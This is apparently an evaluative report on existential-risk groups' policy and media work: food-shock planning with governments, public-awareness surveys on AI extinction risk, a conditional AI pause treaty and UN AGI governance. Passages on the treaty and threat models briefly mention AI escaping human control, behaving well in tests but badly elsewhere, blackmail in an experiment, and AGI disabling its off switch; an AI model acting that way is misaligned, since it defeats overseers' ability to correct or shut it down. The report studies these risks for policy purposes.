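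### Argentina's new disaster plan

Argentina is the best test so far, because the government was rewriting its national disaster plan when the proposal arrived. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, the Spanish-language group now called ORCG, wrote *Food Security in Argentina* (2023) with ALLFED. The team compared Latin American countries on supply chains, political stability, government effectiveness and how much food they could grow in a nuclear winter. It chose Argentina because the country could probably feed itself and still have food to export. The team interviewed 11 people, including four from ALLFED, so the report is not an independent check on ALLFED's ideas.

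It made eight recommendations. Four were about water supply, rationing and waste, open trade, and a single source of public information in an emergency. The other four applied ALLFED's food measures to Argentina, such as redirecting feed and biofuel crops and reviving the national seaweed industry. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales asked for a working group drawn from several ministries to start this work.

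Silvia La Ruffa, who ran the national disaster-management system, wrote the foreword in June 2023. She acknowledged that the national plan did not cover a sudden loss of sunlight, invited the group to join the system's advisory council of civil society organizations, and said she hoped the next plan would draw on the recommendations.

A new government took office that December and reorganized the state. The disaster system had 19 technical commissions when La Ruffa wrote, but República Argentina's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (2026) provides for ten, after officials merged subjects to make the system more efficient. More than seventy participants from government, science, business and civil society helped draft the plan. Officials presented it to the national council in August 2025, and the security minister approved it on April 14, 2026, according to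 Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional's *Resolución 334/2026* (2026).

The press presented the result as a plan for familiar disasters. El Cronista's *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* (2026) put floods, fires and droughts in its headline and noted that floods make up 60% of the recorded events. JuanGarcia and colleagues list no Argentine success in their review of ALLFED's year, which they published three months after the plan went to the council. La Ruffa's foreword therefore shows that one senior official took the idea seriously, but not that the state acted on it. ORCG was also running short of money in the spring of 2025, just when somebody needed to press the case with the new officials.

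ALLFED also trained some of the people who would advise ministers in a crisis. In 2024 it ran an online workshop on sunlight loss for Argentina's agricultural risk experts. One participant, María de Estrada, had coordinated the government office that monitors farming emergencies. She told ALLFED (2024) that such disasters were very unlikely, but that the measures resembled those for emergencies the country had already faced. She is partly right, since a drought plan also needs rules for sharing food and supporting farmers, but it would not normally cover where to find cold-tolerant seed for half the country.

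### A study for Singapore

The government of Singapore, which imports more than 90% of its food, commissioned ALLFED to examine the country's exposure to several global food failures up to 2040 and the likely effect on import costs. ALLFED compared today's weaknesses with past food shocks, made high and low projections of future ones, and modeled how likely major disruptions were. The scenarios included volcanic eruptions, pandemics and climate change. JuanGarcia and colleagues call the client the "Singapore Food Security Agency", but its name is the Singapore Food Agency.

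This is the strongest evidence that a government values ALLFED's expertise. The topic was also well chosen, because finance ministries already track import bills and the study did not require anyone to plan for the end of farming.

Singapore has changed its food policy too. It had aimed to produce 30% of its food locally by 2030. Green Queen's *Singapore Replaces '30 By 30' Policy with New Food Security Plan* reports that the country dropped this target for a strategy that combines local production with more varied imports, stockpiles and international partnerships. The Singapore Food Agency warns in *Our Singapore Food Story 2* that disruptions can last for months or even years. ALLFED claims no credit for the new strategy, which could easily have come from either a study of import shocks or common sense.

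*Singapore's Food Security Policy* (2026), from the NUS Centre for Governance and Sustainability, gives a reason to doubt that any study was decisive. It counts five major changes in the country's food strategy since independence in 1965, each following an external shock. If a government as well organized as Singapore's changes course only after a shock, ALLFED will have trouble persuading others to prepare for a disaster with no recent precedent. ALLFED might do better to have plans ready for the months after a smaller crisis, when ministers are looking for them.

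### Briefings, round tables and a failed bid

ALLFED applied unsuccessfully to Australia's Disaster Ready Fund, the federal government's main program for disaster resilience, for a project on how farms could adapt quickly after a catastrophe. Fourteen organizations wrote letters of support, including the state of Victoria's agriculture department and farming groups from its wheat belt. ALLFED was encouraged by the letters, which show that some farmers and state officials saw a use for the work. But they are weaker evidence of support than a grant would have been, because writing them didn't require anyone to choose this project over others.

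The following year ALLFED joined a round table at the Australian National University with senior officials from the emergency management agency, the home affairs department and the prime minister's department. It then described its Australian work to donors as "federal collaborations". At the end of 2025, ALLFED was still seeking $90,000 to $130,000 for a national food resilience strategy, similar sums for Southeast Asia and somewhat less for the European Union.

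The other contacts are at an earlier stage. The results in the table are the ones ALLFED itself has reported.

| Government or body | What ALLFED did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Gave expert advice on critical supply chains in 2024 | None |
| Nordic Council | Sent a briefing to its Swedish presidency in 2024, with the think tank Langsikt | None |
| Brazil | Discussed extreme risks with the government for the first time in 2025 | Plans for wider work in Latin America |
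| Japan | Formed a partnership with the University of Tokyo's public policy school in 2025 | A joint commentary awaiting publication |
| United Nations | Took part in the disaster-risk office's Global Platform in Geneva in June 2025 | New partners |

The Japanese partnership is meant to give ALLFED access to Japan's government, but the joint commentary is about cooperation between Britain and Southeast Asia. At the Geneva meeting, Noah Wescombe, ALLFED's head of policy, argued that national disaster plans should cover volcanic winters and simultaneous crop failures. Such meetings may be useful because officials who write national plans attend them, but they don't oblige any country to change its plan. In 2024, ALLFED also joined the advocacy group Global Shield and others in asking for the Pact for the Future to include UN "emergency platforms" for coordinating the response to a global shock.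 Even if a coalition like this succeeds, it is hard to tell how much one small member contributed.

### Food in the American catastrophe law

The United States has had a law on global catastrophic risk since December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defense bill. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had introduced it that June. The original version would have created a committee of agencies under the president, but the final one gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

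One of their two main tasks is to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years and report to Congress every ten years. The other is to add an annex to the federal government's emergency plans with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise. The planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the military is too busy to help much. These assumptions are close to the ones ALLFED uses in its work on the loss of industry.

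The Act, in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code, lists food first among basic needs, ahead of water and shelter. But its list of officials to involve has no one from the Department of Agriculture, although it includes the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation. Its examples of sectors that might fail are transport, communications, energy, health care and water, but not farming. These omissions suggest that Congress was thinking more about delivering food than growing it. Homeland Security can still plan for failed harvests, because the Act lets it consult anyone else it thinks appropriate.

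The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' explanation of the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), doesn't mention ALLFED either. Two of its four footnotes cite the Global Challenges Foundation's 2021 report as a source on the risks the world faces. These citations show that the staff who prepared the explanation used the foundation's work, but not that the foundation caused the bill.

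The research organization RAND produced Homeland Security's assessment. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote it as research for the department, not as official policy. RAND announced it on October 31, 2024, ten months after the law's deadline for the first report to Congress. According to RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), it covers AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Three of these could cause a sudden loss of sunlight, but none of the five recommendations in RAND's summary mentions food, according to the copy in *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos* from Argentina's defense university (UNDEF).

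Greg McKelvey, a senior researcher at RAND who used to work in the White House science office, said in 2024 that his RAND colleagues greatly admired ALLFED's work and that he had felt the same while in government. So people near the center of American policy have read the research, which is an achievement for a group this small, but their interest did not put food among the headline recommendations.

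ALLFED's ideas would fit naturally in the annex, which has to explain how people would eat. But U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex, and the deadline for the exercise runs from the day the annex is finished, so a department with other priorities could postpone both indefinitely. The scientific uncertainty that the National Academies described gives officials another reason to wait. It makes an expensive program harder to defend, but it does not justify having no plan, because stored grain and rationing rules would be useful across a wide range of outcomes.

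### Pausing biofuel in an emergency

ALLFED's most specific request to a government concerns American biofuel. In the third quarter of 2025, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy gave ALLFED what JuanGarcia and colleagues call a "significant grant" to campaign for a mechanism that would automatically pause biofuel production in a global food shock, so that the crops could feed people instead. The published description doesn't include a trigger level or legal wording, both of which would be difficult to write.

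An automatic pause has to be tied to a published number. Grain prices are available daily and rise when countries ban exports as well as when harvests fail. But they also jump when oil becomes expensive or traders panic, and the fuel industry would dispute every pause. An official forecast of the world harvest is harder to dispute. Congress might set the trigger at a fall of 5%, the loss of calories at which ALLFED starts to count an event as a catastrophe. The forecast would arrive later, though, and would miss a crisis in which harvests were good but trade had stopped. Congress could combine the two measures, using prices to start a short pause and the forecast to decide whether to extend it.

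The corn that the United States turns into fuel could feed about 600 million people, or 7% of the world's population. If fuel production continued through the six-month delay that Rivers and colleagues assumed, it would use up half a year of food for those people. After a severe nuclear winter, a pause would mostly save corn already harvested, because the next American crop would fail. In a milder shock, such as bad harvests in several countries at once, a pause could help for as long as the shortage lasted.

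The corn would not automatically reach hungry people, because a pause would lower its price and livestock farmers might buy much of it for feed. To prevent this, the government would have to limit the use of grain as feed or buy the corn and send it where people needed it.

The legal change would start with the Renewable Fuel Standard, a program Congress created in 2005 that requires fuel companies to use set amounts of biofuel. The Clean Air Act already lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waive the requirement if it would severely harm the economy. But the agency has to consult other departments, take public comments and judge each case. It refused requests from Texas in 2008 and from several states during the 2012 drought. Congress would probably have to amend the Act to replace this case-by-case judgment with a fixed rule. Even then, refiners might keep buying ethanol, because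 it raises the octane of gasoline and can be cheaper than oil. To guarantee a pause, the government would also need the power to stop plants from making ethanol.

Federal policy has been moving toward more biofuel. In March 2026, the EPA allowed gasoline with more ethanol as fuel prices soared, days before an expected increase in the blending requirements, according to Inside Climate News' *As Prices Soar, EPA Greenlights Higher Ethanol Blends in Gasoline*. The EPA published the new requirements on April 1 in *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026). Corn and soybean growers and biofuel producers generally want higher requirements, while refiners want lower ones, so refiners are ALLFED's most likely allies in industry.

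The country could keep high biofuel quotas in normal years and still pause them in an emergency. The more corn it turns into fuel, the more it could release as food, so a large biofuel industry could act as a food reserve that costs the government little to maintain. Corn growers might not lose much, since a global shortage would keep prices high. Ethanol plants would lose their income during the pause, and a bill that did not compensate them would win little support in the farm states.

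## Does the Existential Risk Observatory's media work change what people believe about AI?

The Existential Risk Observatory, Otto Barten's small group in Amsterdam, starts with the public, while ALLFED and ORCG take their proposals straight to officials. Barten thinks laws to reduce the risk from AI fail largely because few people know about the risk. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" he asked donors in late 2024.

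His example was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. The example doesn't fit his theory well, because the legislature passed the bill when, by the Observatory's own count, only about 15% of Americans were aware of the problem. Wider awareness might have made the bill harder to veto, but it clearly wasn't needed to win a majority of lawmakers.

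The Observatory has tested whether media coverage makes people aware of existential risk from AI. Its experiments suggest that reading a single article changes what many people say about the risk a few minutes later. Its surveys show a large rise in awareness in the United States, but the group publishes far too little to have caused much of it.

### Articles, debates and members of parliament

The Observatory began with opinion pieces in a large Dutch newspaper. By November 2024 it had published four pieces in *TIME* and about 20 other media items in two years. Barten wrote one of the *TIME* pieces with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. In another article, Barten and Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the protest movement PauseAI, called for a pause in AI development.

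The group also brings experts and politicians together. Existential Risk Observatory's *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk* describes an evening in Amsterdam with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who spoke by video link, and two Dutch members of parliament. The organizers hoped the experts would influence the politicians. Tickets were free, and they filled the 320-seat hall. The event cost less than €2,000 and took about four weeks' work by two senior team members.

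Both politicians then asked for a follow-up meeting. The organizers took this as a good sign but admitted that AI was "just one of fifty issues" for the politicians. The Dutch parliament had passed a motion for more AI safety research before the debate. Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, the program for another evening at the same venue, describes such a motion by the MP Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, which passed unanimously. The Observatory had been meeting MPs before its debate, so it may have helped build support for the motion, but it doesn't claim credit for the vote.

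Several people in the audience wanted more debate, since most of the panelists agreed with one another. The organizers had chosen not to invite a skeptic because they thought skeptics already get plenty of attention and might make the evening less effective. That choice makes sense for a campaign, but it also makes the politicians' openness afterward weak evidence that the case would hold up against a good opponent. Later events had more varied panels. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio* lists journalists from *TIME* and *The Economist* and an official from the Dutch foreign ministry.

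### How many Americans think of AI without a prompt

In December 2022 the Observatory began asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The question doesn't mention AI, and anyone who names it anywhere on the list counts as aware. "Robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" does not. For each wave of the survey, the group recruits about 300 adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

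The first four results come from the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The fifth, from after the summer of 2026, comes from an update by the same organization. The last column compares each rise with the sampling error expected in a survey of only 300 people.

| Wave | Share naming AI | Change in points | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
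| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 2.8 |
| After summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | 2.7 |

The standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 300 people, it is 2.7 percentage points for a share of 34% and 2.5 for 24%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.7² + 2.5², or about 3.7 points, so the 10-point rise from 24% to 34% is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. The whole rise from 7% to 34% is nearly nine standard errors, but the rise from 12% to 15% is only about one and could easily be noise.

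Barten also suspects that awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT. Awareness rose by about half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by roughly one point a month after that, but the difference between those rates is less than one and a half standard errors, which is too small to establish that growth has sped up. He concedes that there are too few survey waves to be sure.

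The first two waves are also not fully comparable. Their figures match the answers participants gave at the start of two of the group's media experiments. One experiment recruited 350 Americans, and the other recruited 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, so the 7% figure may include some Dutch answers.

These calculations assume a random sample of Americans, which Prolific does not provide. A reader of the group's first experiment warned that Prolific's users are liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Some respondents were also careless and gave contradictory answers. For these reasons, Barten doesn't think the 34% means much by itself. The trend is more reliable than the percentage itself, because a bias that stays the same in every wave can't create a rise.

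The measure of awareness reflects how readily AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction. Someone who knows the argument about AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all likelier would count as unaware. Barten replied to this objection that few people have three other serious extinction worries, but that may dismiss it too quickly. When YouGov let Americans choose up to three causes from a list in 2023, 55% chose nuclear war and 38% climate change, against about 17% for AI. The measure can also count people as aware when they are not, since a person who writes "robots" may be thinking of a film, or of armed drones under human command. One reader thought that if a quarter of the public put AI in their top three, the work of raising awareness was nearly finished.

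Many more people express concern about AI when a poll mentions the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three months earlier, only 12% of the Observatory's respondents had named AI unprompted. When Kestin and Soares put the same statement to people waiting for a talk on AI extinction at Harvard in March 2026, 93% agreed, though people who attend such a talk are hardly typical.

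Answers to the two kinds of question have also changed differently. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that the share of people who say they are concerned about losing control of AI held steady at around 60% in various polls. Over roughly the same years, the Observatory's figure more than tripled, to 24%. Perhaps most people were always willing to agree that AI could be dangerous, and only the number who think of it unprompted has grown. An idea that people remember unprompted is more likely to affect how they vote.

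### What one article or video does

Alexia Georgiadis ran the Observatory's first experiment in December 2022. Ten groups of 50 people each read one news article or watched one video about AI and extinction, and answered the same questions before and after. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, an average of 40% of participants added AI to their list of extinction risks or moved it higher, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

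In April 2023 the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports that awareness increased for 52% of people who saw an item from *The Economist*, and for 48% of those who saw items from CNN or CNBC, or a *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development. The figure was around 30% for two items from Fox News. Yudkowsky's article also raised the average estimate of the risk by 11 percentage points, the largest increase of the seven. The *TIME* piece by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about four points, tied for the smallest increase.

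The group concluded that trusted outlets persuade people better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the four leading outlets, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox. But with 50 people per item, each result has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the order of the top four is not meaningful. The gap between them and Fox is probably real, but the items also differed in length, speakers and argument, which could help explain it.

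A larger problem is that neither experiment had a control group that was shown unrelated material. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally mention AI when asked about extinction a minute later. Some will also guess what the researchers want to hear. The scoring made this worse by counting every rise as a success and every fall as "no effect", so even people who answered at random would have produced some successes. The change in the average estimate is a better measure because falls offset rises, but prompting can still affect it.

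Neither experiment included a later follow-up with participants. Barten tells donors that 34% to 50% of readers of the group's articles newly connect AI with extinction, and that about half of this effect lasts. The 34% to 50% range comes from tests of 50 people per item, and the estimate of how much lasts comes from earlier research by others.

Even if both numbers are right, they can't explain the national trend. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so one percentage point is about 2.65 million people. If 17% to 25% of readers changed their minds permanently, 11 to 16 million Americans would have to read an article to raise the national figure by one point. The full rise of 27 points would take more readers than the country has adults, far more than four pieces in *TIME* could have reached.

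### What caused the rise

The Observatory doesn't say that its media work changed what people believe. It linked the rise in early 2023 to news coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of its participants had heard of by April. Barten attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to what he calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, along with the media attention it received. He offers this as a personal impression, and no survey has included a question about where respondents got the idea.

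Mainstream coverage was easy to find. In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) told general readers that people in the industry call their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". But coverage doesn't explain awareness equally well across the whole period. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) claimed that people had stopped discussing the end of the world and started using AI for work, school and children's parties. Yet awareness had risen from 15% to 24% in the 20 months to December 2025. Either the conversation faded less than the Centre thought, or people who used better AI systems drew their own conclusions.

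Other campaigns reach far more people than the Observatory. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays popular video makers to cover AI risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, one paid collaboration got 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million, while all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together got just over 8,000 in 2025 and early 2026. View counts don't measure whether viewers changed their minds. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

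ControlAI's method fits the Observatory's findings fairly well. In the first experiment, videos worked better than articles, but participants trusted mainstream outlets more than YouTube channels. A video by a familiar science presenter offers both the more effective format and a trusted source. The Observatory's work has the advantage of being cheap, at an estimated $35,000 for about two leading articles and ten smaller ones. A piece in *TIME* may also reach officials who would never watch a sponsored video.

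PauseAI relies on protests, which the BBC, Politico and others have covered, and wants a treaty that would stop AI development now. Barten once called for a pause alongside PauseAI's founder, but has since proposed something he hopes more governments could accept.

### A treaty that stops AI only when it becomes too dangerous

Barten proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *TIME* on November 15, 2024 (TIME author page, *Otto Barten*). The article, reposted as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, builds on "if-then commitments", promises to act if AI systems become dangerously capable. Signatories, which would have to include the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training in their countries once AI came too close to escaping human control. Narrow systems for tasks such as climate modeling could continue.

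A fuller version, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025), divides the trigger into two steps. The first is the amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and it is fairly easy to monitor because few companies make and run the necessary chips. Other proposals set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The paper leaves the number to the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, which would also revise it as training methods improved.

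The institutes would test each model above that threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. In the second step, if an institute decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse, the government would have to make sure that development paused. Unlike some rival plans, this one has no exemption for an international research laboratory.

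To catch cheating, cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one used. Governments would track chip sales through customs and financial records, look for data centers by satellite and by their electricity use, and inspect sites. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible of these methods and devices built into the chips the least feasible. The Observatory has promoted such devices anyway. Its *Can a small startup prevent AI loss of control?* advertises an evening with a company developing one.

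The treaty depends heavily on tests that don't yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model might also behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. When Barten reposted the *TIME* article under its original headline, "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem", a reader called it clickbait, because the safety institutes would have to work out the crucial part later. Barten changed the title and agreed that when to pause was still an open question.

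The article's one numerical standard is also hard to apply. A developer could continue if it showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which Barten describes as the limit that society accepts for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from known parts and decades of operation, but nothing similar exists for AI. As Axios notes, there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone. If regulators applied the standard strictly, no developer could meet it, and the conditional pause would become unconditional for every general model above the threshold.

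Getting the two leading countries to sign may be harder still. A reader of *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025), Barten's summary of the longer proposal, pointed out that the United States and China see each other as rivals and had become less willing to bind themselves. Each government would also have to enforce the pause against its own companies, and the proposal has no penalty for one that refuses. Scholefield and colleagues suggest trade and a share in AI's benefits as incentives, but these would attract countries that are behind in AI more than the two that are ahead. They accept that the public and politicians may not support a treaty until they see concrete harm, and they recommend that companies report AI incidents in the meantime.

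### How would AI cause extinction?

In 2026 the Observatory turned to the question of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which its media work had mostly not covered. It is collecting every published account of how this could happen, together with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. The Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment* explains that researchers disagree widely about this. Some expect a system to improve itself and seize power. Others worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in society. Barten thinks that researchers often talk past one another because they have different scenarios in mind, and that politicians and the public are even more confused.

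The first stage is a systematic review. According to *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, the team searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, and published in advance its rules for which documents to include. To qualify, a document has to develop an account of the steps that lead to catastrophe, or a way of classifying such accounts. The team is also asking experts for anything it missed. In later stages, it would look for the assumptions behind the disagreements and examine which policies suit which danger.

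The answer matters for the group's treaty. Limits on training large models could help against a sudden takeover but would do much less against gradual disempowerment, which Barten has said the treaty doesn't cover. Jascha Bareis and colleagues have already reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. The summary in Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes the discussion as fragmented, with bold claims that often lack support. The Observatory's review will include forum posts, where many of these arguments first appeared, so it should give a fuller picture, though it may not be a more favorable one.

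### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for the Seismic Foundation (a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI), think campaigners should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction. They argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes dangerous, and struggle to care about a threat unlike anything in their own lives.

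To test this, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18 and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, mental health and inequality.

This is good evidence about which theme to choose for a petition, but much weaker evidence that talk of extinction drives people away. The method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six work. It also measures which message people prefer, not what they later do or believe.

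Other evidence counts against the idea that people simply shut the subject out. In the Observatory's experiments, people who had not chosen the topic still raised their estimates of the risk after reading about it. Kestin and Soares found something similar at Harvard, where Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and then answered objections. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterward and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The sample was tiny, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

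People could still avoid the subject earlier, when they decide what to read. But one YouTuber told the *Inquirer* that his video about an AI experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. Mentioning death seems to attract clicks at least some of the time, though campaigners who use such headlines could lose the trust that the Observatory's articles depend on.

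Another objection is that talk of future extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who argues that such stories draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, looked for this effect and did not find it. Their result is better evidence about readers than about governments, which have limited time. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy in the United States, told the *Inquirer* that the fight between the AI industry and safety campaigners has polarized policymakers just when civil rights need more of their attention.

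Much of the disagreement over messaging comes from different goals. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand AI regulation of some kind and expect protection against the worst risks to follow. The Observatory wants rules aimed at preventing extinction, and it admits that majority support for those is still unlikely. A campaign about jobs might produce retraining programs and limits on automated hiring without slowing the development of a dangerous model. But the Observatory has found that some people who don't name AI as an extinction risk would support a government-mandated pause, so voters may back its main policy without sharing its concern about extinction.

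Frightening people about AI may also work better when they hear about a remedy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation that tested messages on 1,200 Americans, reports that fear and a credible message raised people's sense of the risk. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it. This suggests that articles like Barten's treaty piece would be more effective than a warning alone, provided that readers believe the treaty would work.

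## What has the Millennium Project achieved at the United Nations on AGI?

Jerome Glenn, the head of the Millennium Project, wants the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, which could lead to a treaty and perhaps a new UN agency. Since 2024 he has won the support of a council of former Assembly presidents and recruited some of the world's best-known AI researchers, but there is no public sign that any member state has asked for the session. The UN has become much more worried about AI in that time, mostly for reasons other than his campaign.

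AGI is a fairly new subject for the Millennium Project, which divides its work among fifteen "global challenges", including clean water, the gap between rich and poor, organized crime, energy and the status of women. AI is not one of them and falls somewhere between "global convergence of IT" and "science and technology". The project's *State of the Future* report has been annual since 1997, according to *The Millennium Project*, although the 20th edition came out only in 2024. The project also has a State of the Future Index, which combines many measures of progress into one score for the world's outlook.

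### Fifty-five leaders and 22 questions

Glenn's campaign grew out of the project's three-phase study of AGI governance. For the first phase, in 2023, his team collected the views of 55 AI leaders on 22 questions about where AGI might come from, what values it should have, and how to govern and control it. The leaders came from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia.

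According to slides by The Millennium Project (2023), the team interviewed about 25 of the 55 experts and "documented" another 30. FFRC (2023), a futures research center at the University of Turku in Finland, notes that the experts answered only the questions they wanted to. In its press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), The Millennium Project warned that advanced AI might arrive sooner than expected and bring unprecedented risks unless governments quickly agreed on rules.

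The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi, the project's favorite method. A Delphi study collects expert judgments without a meeting. Traditionally, the organizers send out a questionnaire, study the answers and use them to write the next one. A Real-Time Delphi runs on a website, where participants can see one another's answers and reasons and revise their own until the deadline. The project had already used one to assess *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's reform plan, with answers from 189 people in 54 countries, according to Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future*.

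The AGI version ran from November 15 to December 31, 2023. In one question, participants rated how effective a UN AGI agency would be if it left some functions to the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme. They used a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and could add comments. They could then read other people's answers. One participant expected governments to trust such an agency more than any alternative. Another wrote, "All existing institutions are dangerously slow." Until the deadline, participants could return as often as they liked to change their ratings or reply to comments. The project had promised in its invitation not to connect names with answers unless people signed them, so junior researchers could safely contradict famous ones. After the deadline, the staff counted the ratings and condensed the comments.

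Of the 184 people who answered this question, 25 chose "very high", 60 "high", 54 "50/50", 33 "low" and 12 "very low". The table compares the agency with the other four models in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Some shares are a percentage point lower than the published ones, which are sums of rounded percentages.

| Model of governance | People who rated it | Rated "high" or "very high" | Share |
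|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies and others, with narrow AI systems doing much of the work | 179 | 90 | 50% |
| UN AGI agency, with some functions left to existing bodies | 184 | 85 | 46% |
| Decentralized AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 84 | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few centers under international supervision | 180 | 75 | 42% |
| UN AI agency with a separate division for AGI | 190 | 78 | 41% |

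Eighty-five participants thought a UN agency would be effective, and 84 thought the same of AGI that nobody owns. Participants could rate both highly, but the two ideas are nearly opposite, so the group had not settled on the UN.

### What the ratings can establish

The study is most useful as a collection of arguments. Its participants raised most of the objections that a UN agency would face, and Glenn's team printed them at length. The study is much weaker as evidence of what experts in general think.

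One reason is that the project found participants mainly through its Nodes, so the panel leaned toward people who already knew the organization and cared enough about AGI to spend time on a long questionnaire. Although 338 people from 65 countries signed in, only 229 answered any questions. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* later credits the assessment to 335 people, which must include about a hundred who signed in but answered nothing. The publisher of Glenn's book of the same title (Glenn, 2025) advertises the thinking of "300 AGI experts", although the project had widened the second phase to include diplomats, lawyers, ethicists and politicians.

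The wording of the questions is another problem. Several assumed there would be a UN agency and asked which features it should have. For example, 70% of participants gave nine or ten out of ten to the ability to turn off an AGI that broke its rules, and 75% did so for a rule against an AGI disabling its off switch. These are sensible views about AGI, but someone who opposed the agency could hold them too, so they don't amount to support for it.

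Some of the ratings also make the panel look less expert than its label suggests. Sixty percent gave a nine or ten to requiring that AGI respect Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction. One participant pointed out that Asimov repeatedly showed how badly the laws worked. Only 28% gave such a high score to learning from the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, which was probably the most practical item on the list.

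Seeing the running results might also push people toward the majority, especially on questions they know little about. The published report gives only the final ratings, so outsiders can't tell how many people changed their minds or why. But this pressure is a smaller worry than self-selection. The answers about the UN agency remained spread across the whole scale, which suggests that the pressure to agree was weak here.

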